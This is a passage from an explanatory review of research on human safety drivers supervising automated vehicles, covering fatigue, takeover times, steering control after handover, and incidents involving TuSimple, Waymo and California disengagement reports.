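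Many participants became sleepy in less than an hour, but the result doesn't show how much of their fatigue came from the length of the drive and how much from having nothing to do. The experiment also simulated conditional automation, which doesn't require drivers to watch constantly. Test drivers do have to, and this may keep them more awake or tire them in a different way.

Coyne and colleagues distinguish fatigue from drowsiness, but their results show that one can easily resemble the other. An employer can use blinking and heart rate to detect that a driver is struggling, but not to determine whether the driver needs a different task or sleep.

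Many experiments exclude people who are short of sleep. Strayer and colleagues required at least six hours the night before, and Eddine and colleagues required seven. Biondi and Jajo ran their drives between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. These restrictions make it easier to isolate the effect of automation, but they leave out conditions some test drivers face, such as the night shifts needed to run Nuro's robotaxis around the clock. For those drivers, sleepiness would add to any decline these experiments found.

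### Why did truck drivers tire less?

Automation doesn't always make people more tired. In *The Influence of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Fatigue Development*, Huang, Wang and He (2025) found that long-haul truck drivers in real-world conditions were significantly less fatigued with driver assistance than when driving manually. The study used eye tracking, response times and the drivers' own ratings of sleepiness. Its findings contrast with earlier research on cars.

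Huang and colleagues suggest that professional drivers may adapt better to the technology, and that simulators may not fully capture real driving. The first explanation would be good news for companies that recruit experienced drivers for testing. But the study can't show that professional experience made the difference, because it compared assisted driving with manual driving and didn't compare professionals with ordinary motorists using the same system.

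Another, simpler possibility is that assistance removes more active fatigue than it adds passive fatigue, because steering a heavy truck for hours is tiring. Test drivers would get the same relief, but they also have to watch for mistakes by unfinished software, and a driver who feels fresher may still miss one. Fatigue and vigilance can change separately, so lower fatigue is only indirect evidence about vigilance.

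### Beyond the first hour

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, while the Oxfordshire bus drivers worked eleven-and-a-half-hour shifts, with breaks and changes of seat. Vasta and Biondi's review includes a few longer sessions, with mixed results. In one on-road experiment, 16 people drove for a total of 180 minutes and responded more slowly to the detection task when assisted. In another, 30 people drove for two hours or more. Their brain responses to unexpected sounds suggested that they had less spare attention in assisted mode, although they rated the workload the same. A third experiment found no difference in perceived strain among 33 people who drove for two hours.

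These results mostly compare assisted with manual driving, so they don't show whether attention is worse in the third hour than in the first. The total times can also overstate how long drivers supervised without a break. For example, the review lists Biondi and Jajo's experiment as 80 minutes, but it consisted of two drives of about 40 minutes with a 15-minute break between them.

In one experiment, 30 drivers drove for at least 40 minutes a day over six to eight weeks. Researchers checked video for signs of fatigue and found no difference between assisted and manual driving. This is mildly reassuring about repeated use, but 40 minutes a day is about the length of a commute, so the result may not apply to hours of supervising. The University of Windsor's announcement of Biondi and Jajo's findings, *Drivers tune out in semi-autonomous vehicles, UWindsor researcher finds*, called for more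 research on long trips.

Attention does not necessarily keep falling at the rate seen in the first half-hour. In Greenlee's 60-student experiment, most of the loss came early, and Mackworth's observers also declined more slowly after their first 30 minutes. Passive fatigue seems to take longer to appear and may still be increasing when a 50- or 60-minute experiment ends. A break could restore much of a driver's vigilance, as it did for Mackworth's observers, but these experiments do not show how much it would restore in the tenth hour of a shift.

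## How long do drivers take to resume control?

Drivers take about 2.7 seconds on average to resume control after an alert or a visible hazard, but the time varies widely. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of the variation comes from how urgent the situation was, what the drivers were doing beforehand and whether the car alerted them. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

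### Starting and stopping the clock

An international standard, ISO 21959, defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, notes that researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some count it from when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others count it from the first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. The review uses the second definition, partly because the time people need to get their hands and feet into position hardly changes between situations, while the time they need to decide what to do varies.

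Takeover time can depend even more on when measurement starts. On a Swedish test track, drivers supervising an automated car could first see an obstacle about 11 seconds before they reached it. The car in front then hid it, began to swerve around it with 3.5 seconds left, and fully uncovered it with 2.5 seconds left. In one group of 30 drivers analysed in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), the median driver began to steer about 1.6 seconds before reaching the obstacle. That driver's takeover time was roughly 9.4 seconds measured from first sight of the obstacle, 1.9 seconds from the start of the swerve, or 0.9 seconds from the full view.

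Zhang and colleagues left out studies in which the hazard and the alert appeared at different times, because nobody could tell which one the drivers had responded to. Some silent failures have no clear starting point. For example, a bus that is going to fail to brake for a queue looks normal until it should have started slowing down.

### Drivers use the time they have

The time budget is the time from the takeover request until the car would hit something or the automation would reach its limit. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) compared budgets of 5 and 7 seconds in *Take over!*. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator and told them the car was flawless and needed no watching. The participants did a visual search task on a screen while the car drove itself at up to 120 km/h. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved, revealing a crash in their lane, and an alert sounded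 at the same moment.

Drivers alerted with 5 seconds to go first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27. With 7 seconds to go, they braked after 3.10 and steered after 3.65. They acted at least a second later when given the two extra seconds, but still had more time left for the manoeuvre. A small comparison group, driving by hand with no alert, reacted in about half the time.

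Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton studied how long drivers take to resume control when there is no hurry. According to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 people aged 20 to 52 took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers advise designers to consider the whole range, not just the average.

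A driver who took 25 seconds could presumably have acted much sooner in an emergency. Takeover time depends on both how fast people can respond and how fast they think they need to, so it is a poor test of readiness unless the situation is urgent. A short time may just mean the driver was in a hurry, and the hurried drivers in Gold's experiment generally handled the car worse.

Longer time budgets slow drivers down only up to a point. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds produced average takeover times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. In another, drivers took almost exactly as long with a 7-second budget as with a 4-second one.

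How much time should a car give? The studies in the review suggest anything from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the speed, the situation and what counts as a good takeover. On average, the suggested budgets left 6.0 seconds to spare after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. An alert that comes too early can backfire, because drivers may see nothing wrong and take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer:

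time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

This could help the user of a finished car, but it does little for a test driver in a silent failure, because a system that doesn't detect its own failure cannot set aside a buffer.

### What makes people slower or faster?

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which is the best way to isolate the effect of a single factor.

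| Condition | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic present* | 0.49 s slower |
| Visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 s slower |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | 0.54 s faster |
| Any alert, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
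| Alert by sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert only* | 1.41 s faster |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Age had no consistent effect on takeover time. The mean takeover time and its standard deviation had a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make some drivers very slow.

Most of these factors favour a test driver who follows the rules, because such a driver has no phone in hand, keeps their eyes open and has taken over many times before. In studies of Level 2 automation, where drivers have to watch the road, takeover times averaged 2.14 seconds, compared with 2.80 seconds at higher levels. But the benefit of practice seen in experiments may not fully carry over to test driving. Someone taking over for the second time in an experiment has just learned that the car can fail, often in exactly this way, while a test driver whose vehicle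 has run well for a week may have stopped expecting a failure.

The meta-analysis also can't show whether drivers take over more slowly after monitoring for a long time. Zhang and colleagues did not code drowsiness or how long the automation had been driving, because the original papers often didn't report them.

Newer experiments focus more on the situation and on what the driver has noticed. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, had people take over for either a pedestrian or a crash ahead while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or doing a memory task. The type of hazard affected how people controlled the car more than the extra tasks did, with pedestrians leading to longer and more variable manoeuvres. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 466 simulated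 takeovers by 57 drivers, who had 7 seconds to take over each time. Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster.

That result supports the case for keeping test drivers engaged with the traffic around them. However, each participant faced nine takeovers, and every request came within a minute of the start of a session, so participants knew to expect an alert soon.

### From seconds to metres

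At 40 mph (17.9 metres a second), a car travels about 15 metres before braking begins if the driver responds in 0.85 seconds, and about 45 metres if the driver takes 2.5 seconds. The shorter time is close to the fastest manufacturer's average in the real-car records that Liang and colleagues cite.

Suppose both drivers then brake hard, at 7 metres per second squared. Each needs about 23 more metres to stop, so the driver who reacted faster stops after about 38 metres. The slower one passes that point still doing 40 mph, because they have not yet touched the brake.

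When a vehicle is drifting, the sideways distance matters more. If it drifts at half a metre per second, again an invented figure, it moves about 40 centimetres before the faster driver responds and 1.25 metres before the slower one does. It may still be in its lane after 40 centimetres, but after 1.25 metres it could easily be in front of an oncoming lorry.

### When no alert comes

Test drivers often have to detect an error without an alert, but there is far less evidence about this. Only 34 of the 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected came from conditions with no takeover request. These averaged 2.40 seconds, compared with 2.75 seconds with a request, even though an alert saved time whenever researchers compared the two directly. The average was probably lower without a request because those studies mostly asked people to watch the road, while many of the others gave them something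 else to do.

These averages also have a blind spot. A driver who never responds has no takeover time to include.

Even a fast response may come too late. In the simulator experiment *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people supervised a car that reached the limit of its steering in a bend. They had to move their hands to the wheel first, and their steering reaction times were 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, well below Zhang's average, yet all of them crossed into the oncoming lane. The car also braked suddenly for no reason, and 25 of the 32 failed to override it with the accelerator. Half the participants had received information about the system similar to that in a car manual.

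*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) examined failures of automated steering. How quickly drivers responded, and how much their responses varied, depended on how severe the failure was and how mentally busy they were. A model built from these results predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

Drivers also tend to respond to hazards later when a car is driving for them. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people supervising a simulated car made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than when they drove it themselves, with less time left before a collision. When driving manually, most acted before the hazard had fully developed. Unlike a manual driver, a supervisor has a reason to wait, because the car may be about to deal with the hazard.

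### Watching the obstacle and still hitting it

The Swedish obstacle comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), which reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. All the participants worked for Volvo Cars, but the researchers excluded test drivers and anyone who developed automated driving. Each participant supervised a Volvo that followed another car around a rural track at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and a safety driver in the back. After the Volvo had driven almost perfectly for 30 minutes, the car in front swerved, revealing either a balloon made to look like a stationary car or a full garbage bag.

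| Group | Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | What happened at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 30 | Brief instruction to supervise | None | The car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered, 5 of them only after it had begun to brake |
| Experiment 2 | 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits | Eyes on the road | 5 drivers hit it |
| Experiment 3, first half | 30 | Half-hour class with videos | Eyes on the road | 7 drivers hit it |
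| Experiment 3, second half | 30 | Half-hour class with videos | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | 9 drivers hit it |

In the second and third experiments, the car did not respond to the obstacle, and 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit it, even though the class had taught them that the car would not detect objects in the road. In the second experiment, the car had also drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and 6 of the 16 drivers had not steered it back. A quarter of an hour after this warning, 5 of the 16 still hit the obstacle, which was a bag.

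Pipkorn and colleagues found that all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds, and most of the 21 who crashed were looking straight at the obstacle. None of those 21 braked, about half never began to steer, and about a third never put a hand on the wheel.

Where drivers looked still mattered, although watching the road wasn't enough to guarantee that they avoided a crash. In the third experiment, 38% of those who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. About 70% of all drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half-hour.

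According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers who crashed did not understand that they had to act. Nearly all of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. One recalled thinking "no it might handle this". The drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle.

The timing fits this explanation. Drivers with high and low trust showed visible surprise at about the same point, roughly 7.5 seconds before the obstacle. But the median low-trust driver steered 1.9 seconds before reaching it and the median high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at that speed. The high-trust drivers had noticed something was odd and then waited. However, 25 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle, and participants rated their trust after the event, so having crashed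 may have affected their answers.

The reminders did change where drivers looked. Without them, 11 of 30 drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. One stared at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another fell asleep. In the second experiment, with reminders, no driver looked away for more than eight seconds.

The hands-on-wheel rule got drivers to hold the wheel, but they did not steer significantly earlier or crash less often. Pipkorn and colleagues caution that the rule might still help in other failures, such as the car suddenly steering the wrong way, which a driver might counter by reflex.

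It is unclear whether the reminders prevented any crashes, because the only group without them was in a car that braked by itself, and we don't know how many of those 30 drivers would otherwise have hit the obstacle. The experiments show that the crash rate remains substantial even with reminders and a short class, but reminders may still help.

Test drivers might do better, because they know that the software is unfinished and their job is to look for its mistakes. Victor's participants were ordinary drivers on an empty track, and some said that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous. But after half an hour of watching the car drive well, some of them disregarded what they had learned in class, and a test driver may watch it drive well for weeks. The Oxfordshire driver who watched his bus mount the kerb because "it usually corrects itself" was relying on the automation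 much as the drivers who hit the bag had.

An alert can settle who should act. In the doctoral thesis *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) reports that nobody crashed when the car issued a takeover request before the same kind of event. These participants were using a system that let them stop watching the road, so they had less reason to be ready than the drivers supervising the car in Victor's study. They still did better, because the request came early and made it clear that they now had to drive.

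### Can drivers tell how ready they are?

Drivers may not realise how slowly they would react to a hazard when the car is driving. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University experiment in which people covered about six kilometres in a simulator with and without automation. With automation, they rated their awareness of the situation higher but travelled further before reacting to hazards. This happened both when there was a clue, such as another vehicle's indicator, and when a pedestrian suddenly stepped out from behind a sign.

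George Nasser, who led the study, attributes this to drivers monitoring less as they come to trust the car. Another possibility is that drivers notice more of the scene when they aren't steering, as in the billboard experiment, and mistake that for readiness. Either way, feeling alert is weak evidence that a driver is ready to take over, so a company that relies on its test drivers to report when they are no longer fit to monitor may find out too late.

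## How well is the car controlled just after a takeover?

Drivers can start steering within a second or two of an alert and still leave their lane. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, a simulator study for the Mineta Transportation Institute in California, Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019) measured how soon drivers acted and how far the car strayed. They recruited 40 licensed drivers, the oldest of them 65, and 36 finished. The other four did not finish because of motion sickness.

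Participants sat in a stationary BMW facing a wide screen. They practised driving by hand, ending with an S-shaped bend on a three-lane highway. The car then drove itself at about 60 mph for up to half an hour. The researchers told participants to keep watching the road, warned them that the automation might disengage, and asked them to stay in their lane if it did. The automation always disengaged just before a bend of the same shape, at 55 or 65 mph, while a recorded voice repeated "Danger! Take back control". With nobody steering, the car went straight on as the road curved left.

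All 36 drivers steered before touching a pedal, most often after about 1.3 seconds, which is faster than the average of 2.7 seconds across takeover experiments. Yet 25 of them (69%) left their lane, meaning that the car was more than 0.85 metres off centre and a wheel crossed the line.

| Each driver's largest drift from the lane centre | Driving by hand | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 m | 1.45 m |
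| Median | 0.54 m | 1.17 m |
| Best driver | 0.20 m | 0.24 m |
| Worst driver | 1.20 m | 3.94 m |

After a takeover, drivers drifted an average of about 3 feet (0.9 metres) at 55 mph and 6.5 feet (2 metres) at 65 mph. Eight drivers, all at 55 mph, followed the bend more closely after the takeover than they had when driving manually. Drift was greater after 20 to 30 minutes of automation than after less than 10, but the length of automation had no clear effect when Favaro and colleagues compared each driver's drift after the takeover with their drift in manual driving.

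Some of the drift came from steering late rather than steering clumsily. The bends had a radius of 400 metres. A car that goes straight on where the bend starts puts a wheel over the line after about 1.1 seconds at 55 mph, or 0.9 seconds at 65 mph. The alert came slightly before the bend, so drivers had a little longer, but the typical driver, who steered 1.3 seconds after the alert, was already close to the line or over it.

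Drivers' use of the pedals is better evidence of poor control. About 78% accelerated before braking, and speeds reached almost 90 mph. Favaro and colleagues suggest that drivers may have been compensating for the car slowing down when the automation released the accelerator, but say this doesn't explain how much they sped up.

### Drivers who thought they had succeeded

Of the 25 drivers who left their lane, 24 said afterwards that their takeover had been successful. Some may have meant only that they had regained control without crashing. But that can't explain why about a third of the drivers whose first response was to accelerate wrongly remembered braking.

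The Oxfordshire bus drivers who said takeovers were easy could be mistaken in the same way. To learn how well its test drivers take over, a developer should therefore check the vehicle's records as well as ask the drivers.

### An outdated feel for the steering

A driver has to know how far to turn the wheel to get a given change of direction. This depends on speed, the road surface and the vehicle, and people driving by hand continually adjust to changes in these without thinking. In *Getting back into the loop*, a review of research on steering, Mole, Lappi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a driver who hands over control on a slow, dry road and takes it back at higher speed in the rain. The driver may know that conditions have changed but has not yet steered in the new ones.

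Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016), in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, tested how well 22 people steered a real car on a track just after taking over from automation. According to Stanford University's summary, *Taking back control of an autonomous car affects human steering behavior* (2016), each person drove a 15-second course with a lane change, and then the car drove itself back to the start. After four rounds, the researchers changed the steering for ten more. In one version, the steering ratio went from 15:1 to 2:1, so the same hand movement turned the road wheels 7.5 times as far. This imitated the more sensitive steering of a car at higher speed.

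The researchers had warned the drivers about the change in steering ratio and let them try the steering on the straight, but they still turned the wheel too far. The drivers needed more than a minute of steering, spread over up to ten rounds, to steer as smoothly as before. When the researchers restored the original ratio, drivers turned the wheel too little. Drivers did not have this trouble when the researchers made the wheel heavier to turn.

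Nobody went off the course, and the change in ratio was large. Test drivers probably face a milder version of the problem, because they use the same vehicle every day and steer it by hand some of the time. The risk should be greatest for someone who last steered in slow traffic and suddenly has to take over at motorway speed. Mole and colleagues list as an open question how long a driver's feel for the steering lasts without practice.

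### Looking in the wrong part of the road

People who steer by hand mostly look at the road they will reach in one or two seconds, and occasionally glance further ahead. Where they look guides how they steer, and how they steer affects where they look next. When the car steers itself, people look further ahead and spend less time looking at the road just in front of them.

Mole and colleagues describe an experiment by Navarro's team in which some drivers used automatic steering while controlling their own speed. When these drivers took over the steering to avoid an obstacle, they swerved harder than people who had been steering all along, although both groups had looked at the obstacle at about the same time. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports that they also moved further sideways and came closer in time to a collision. Seeing the obstacle early enough therefore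 did not guarantee a smooth manoeuvre. The swerving could have come from where the drivers had been looking, from an outdated feel for the steering, or from both.

Looking far ahead helps test drivers anticipate what might confuse the software, but it may give them less of the information they need to steer smoothly when they take over.

Reaction times don't always reveal these problems. In research by Zeeb's team that the review cites, visual distractions had little effect on how soon people put their hands back on the wheel or looked back at the road, but did affect their steering.

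Some people may control the car better than others just after a takeover. *Highly automated driving*, a study of how individual abilities affect takeovers, found that working memory was the best predictor of avoiding a collision, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Surprisingly, people with greater inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response, were more likely to crash, possibly because they waited longer. Recruiters would need evidence from test drivers before using any of these measures in hiring.

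### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alert, and can happen even when the driver expects the alert. The muscles tense, the eyes blink and the heart speeds up before the driver has worked out what happened. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what they find. A driver can be surprised without being startled, for example when a bus drifts quietly towards the kerb.

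Startle and surprise need different remedies. A gentler alert might reduce startle, but it would not help a driver who can't understand why the vehicle is turning. Surprise takes longer to resolve because the driver has to replace one explanation of events with another.

Experienced professionals can make abrupt, excessive control inputs when they take over unexpectedly, as a pilot of Air France Flight 447 did before it crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled. French investigators attributed the excessive inputs partly to startle and emotional shock at the disconnection, and partly to a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. One accident can't show how much startle contributed and how much surprise did.

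The Mineta study offers weak evidence that an urgent voice isn't harmful in itself. The six participants who found it distracting drifted 1.36 metres on average, slightly less than the whole group did.

### How a correction becomes an overcorrection

Suppose a car drifts to the right and the driver takes over.

1. The drift continues while the driver reacts, so the car needs a bigger correction than it would have needed at first.
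2. The driver turns the wheel by an amount that suited the last time they steered. Sideways acceleration is v²/R, where v is speed and R is the radius of the turn, which depends mainly on the angle of the wheel. If the car is now going twice as fast, the same turn of the wheel produces roughly four times the sideways acceleration.
3. The car takes a moment to respond. A driver who sees no immediate effect may turn the wheel further.
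4. The car crosses the lane towards the left. The driver has to steer back with less room and the same faulty feel for the steering, and may overshoot again.
5. The swings shrink as the driver relearns the steering or slows down. Otherwise the car may end up in the next lane or off the road.

In some of the experiments that Mole and colleagues review, the car's position in the lane varied most in the first few seconds after a takeover and took a few more seconds to settle. Braking early helps because the same turn of the wheel changes the car's direction more slowly at lower speed. The Mineta drivers' tendency to accelerate is therefore worrying.

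However, a big steering movement isn't always an overcorrection. Louw, Markkula and Boer (2017), in *Coming back into the loop*, studied 75 drivers in a simulator and found that how far they turned the wheel was related to how critical the situation was. A sharp swerve may be the only way to avoid a crash that is a second away. To judge a takeover, an analyst needs to know how the driver steered, what path the vehicle took and how much room the driver had.

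### Hands and feet

A driver whose hands are already on the wheel saves the time it takes to reach for it. If reaching took half a second, a figure made up for illustration, a car at 65 mph would travel about 15 metres in that time. The driver can also feel the wheel move, which might help preserve some feel for the steering.

Holding the wheel doesn't ensure that the driver will turn it, as the Swedish test-track experiments showed. Sensors in the wheel can also register movement when the driver isn't steering. When Favaro and colleagues first counted any movement of the wheel as a response, they got "reaction times" of about a thousandth of a second, caused by vibration and by drivers resting their hands on the wheel. They had to look for the first consistent turn in the correct direction instead.

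Less is known about where drivers should keep their feet. Holding a foot over the brake would presumably make braking faster and accidental acceleration less likely, but the Mineta study didn't test this, and doing it for hours would be tiring. The Oxfordshire test drivers mostly used the brake when they took over, unlike most of the Mineta volunteers. Their training may have helped, but they were also driving a bus at lower speeds, where stopping was often the obvious choice.

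### A truck that reached the barrier

On 6 April 2022, a truck belonging to TuSimple, a developer of self-driving technology, veered left on a motorway in Tucson, Arizona. The test driver took over the steering and prevented a serious crash, but only after the left front tyre and bodywork had touched a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt.

*FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2022) quotes TuSimple's report to the federal road safety regulator, in which the company blamed "human error". The driver and a test engineer had tried to engage the automation before its computer had properly started up, and the truck then carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. TuSimple said the automation had been disengaged for about 30 seconds before the crash (Contreras, *TuSimple reports April crash to NHTSA*).

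If so, an outdated feel for the steering probably didn't cause the contact with the barrier, because the driver had just been driving by hand. The driver had also just tried to switch the system on, so a long spell of monitoring hadn't dulled their attention. More likely, a truck turning sharply at motorway speed reaches the barrier before even a ready driver can stop it.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University objected to blaming the people in the cab. They said the truck should not have engaged a system that wasn't working, acted on commands more than a few hundredths of a second old, or been able to turn so sharply at 65 mph. Transport Topics' *TuSimple Cleared by FMCSA Over 2022 Arizona Incident* reports that TuSimple later added automated checks and said the federal investigation had ended without penalties. Better training might have prevented the faulty start-up, but limits on the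 steering would have protected the driver even if it still happened.

### A quick takeover that caused a collision

A Waymo test driver in Mountain View, California, acted quickly but chose the wrong manoeuvre on 19 October 2018. According to Waymo's account in the California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), the car was driving itself at about 21 mph in the second lane when a car on its left began to move over to get around a truck. The test driver took control and started to change into the third lane, on the right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just moved into that lane from behind to overtake. The two vehicles collided at the Waymo car's right rear corner, and the motorcyclist went to hospital.

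Waymo reports in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that the driver had not seen the motorcyclist. Its test drivers take defensive driving courses that cover fast-moving situations, so this was a trained professional responding deliberately to a real hazard. Judged by takeover time, the response would have counted as a success.

Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had left the system in control. The simulated car slowed down, moved over slightly within its lane, and avoided a collision. Waymo has an interest in this result, and any such simulation depends on assumptions about how other road users would have behaved. Still, slowing down in the same lane would have kept the car out of the motorcyclist's path.

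The case complicates the Oxfordshire trainer's rule, "if in doubt, take back control". A needless takeover usually means losing only some test data, but it can injure someone if the driver swerves without knowing what is beside the car. Drivers may need a second rule for what to do once they have control, such as braking in their lane unless they know the next one is clear. They would also have to keep checking their mirrors while the software drives, since there may be no time to check after they take over.

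### When the vehicle injures its driver

Sudden braking can injure test drivers before they can respond. Richman reports at least 24 injuries among Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025, based on US workplace safety data obtained by TechCrunch. The injuries included whiplash and sprains from unexpected braking and swerving. Zoox drivers said their vehicles were still braking too hard in July 2026, often because the software had wrongly detected something on the road.

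Transdev, a contractor that employs Waymo's testers, reported 11 of the injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Most came from aggressive braking. The braking is sometimes justified. One Waymo driver missed 175 days of work after the car braked hard for children in its path. We can't calculate an injury rate from these counts without knowing how many hours the drivers worked.

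The injuries matter for control as well as health. Someone thrown against a seat belt has to recover their posture while deciding whether to override the brakes. Most people in the crash reconstruction experiment failed to override needless braking even in a simulator. Keeping hands close to the wheel is also risky. When one Waymo vehicle unexpectedly reversed, the spinning steering wheel caught the test driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack.

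## What do the reaction times reported in California show?

Test drivers in California took control an average of about 0.8 seconds after an alert, according to figures that companies gave the state between 2015 and 2017. Reaction times from people doing the actual job are rare, but these show only how quickly drivers respond to an alert, which is one part of the job.

Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies testing automated vehicles to report disengagements, or switches from automated to manual driving. In the early annual reports, companies also had to state how long the driver took to assume control (Dinges and Durisek, 2019, *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time*). This time ran from when the vehicle alerted the driver to a failure until the driver had manual control.

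Only the reports for 2015 to 2017 include reaction times. The California DMV rewrote its rules in 2018 and introduced a standard form. A later version, the *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2021), has columns for who started each disengagement, where it happened and why, but not for reaction time.

### Under a second, on average

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first reports, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times. The researchers first compared the two companies, then pooled their data to compare causes and roads.

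| Disengagements | Number | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, system failures | 165 | 0.83 s | 0.53 s |
| Mercedes-Benz, system failures | 487 | 0.84 s | 0.90 s |
| Both, system failures on city streets | 639 | 0.83 s | 0.83 s |
| Both, system failures on highways | 13 | 1.00 s | 0.50 s |
| Both, other road users | 11 | 0.93 s | 0.48 s |
| Both, bad weather | 10 | 0.82 s | 0.58 s |
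| Both, construction zones | 5 | 0.67 s | 0.54 s |

None of the differences between causes or types of road was statistically significant, and some of the groups are tiny.

In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues added a second year of reports and more companies, and found an average reaction time of 0.85 seconds. Their data include the reports that Dixit's team had used, so this isn't independent confirmation.

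Both teams note that an earlier study found nearly the same average reaction time, 0.82 seconds, for braking in test vehicles driven by hand. People in that study took about 0.27 seconds longer in their own cars. Dinges and Durisek also compare the California times with published brake reaction times for car drivers and motorcyclists. These comparisons suggest that test drivers respond to an alert about as quickly as people respond to other signals to brake, but they don't show that test drivers are as aware of the road as someone driving by hand.

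The California average is also much shorter than the 2.7 seconds typical of takeover experiments. Part of the gap probably reflects faster reactions, since test drivers are supposed to be watching the road. On city streets, the most common reaction time was about 0.37 seconds. That leaves little time to move a foot to the brake, so many drivers probably already had their hands on the wheel or were about to take over.

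### What the average hides

An average of 0.83 seconds can include a few reactions that took much longer than a second. At Mercedes-Benz, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. Since reaction times can't be negative, this implies that some drivers took far longer than average. As an invented example, if 482 drivers each took 0.75 seconds and five took 9.5 seconds, the mean would be 0.84 seconds and the standard deviation 0.88, almost exactly the Mercedes-Benz figures.

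Banerjee and colleagues found a long tail of slow reactions. The slowest was a Volkswagen entry of nearly four hours, which they suspected was a measurement error. They must have left it out of their average, because it alone would have raised the average across all 5,328 disengagements by more than 2.5 seconds. They were surely right to leave it out, but a company that filed a reaction time of nearly four hours may also have filed wrong times that looked plausible, which would be much harder to spot.

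The companies measured the reaction times themselves and had an interest in appearing safe. They also reported the times in different formats, and some gave only an upper bound, such as "less than 1 second". Dixit's team discarded these entries, while Banerjee's team counted them at the upper bound, which would make drivers look slower than they were, so not all the errors favor the companies.

Mercedes-Benz also strongly affects the pooled figures. It supplied 75% of the system-failure times that Dixit's team analysed but drove only about 1,700 of the 460,000 test miles. Its cars had a disengagement every 1.7 miles on average, so its drivers had little chance to stop expecting one.

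The most serious limitation is that the reaction times are measured from an alert, so they leave out the time a driver needs to recognise a failure that triggers no alert. If the driver takes two seconds to recognise the failure and another 0.83 seconds to act, the vehicle has been malfunctioning for 2.83 seconds by the time the driver acts. Banerjee and colleagues similarly thought that in two collisions in Mountain View, too little time remained to act once the fault had become apparent.

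The figures also leave out drivers who never take over. In February 2016 a Google car in autonomous mode sideswiped another vehicle after its software wrongly predicted that the other vehicle would give way. Dixit and colleagues list 12 collisions, and this was the only one in which the automated vehicle was at fault. The test driver had not taken over, so they had either missed the danger or also expected the other vehicle to give way.

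### Do drivers slow down as the miles add up?

Both teams found that drivers reacted more slowly as a company's total automated mileage grew. Banerjee's team reported correlations of 0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They concluded that drivers become less alert as the system improves. Dixit's team had found similar correlations in the first year's data, 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz, and attributed them to growing trust.

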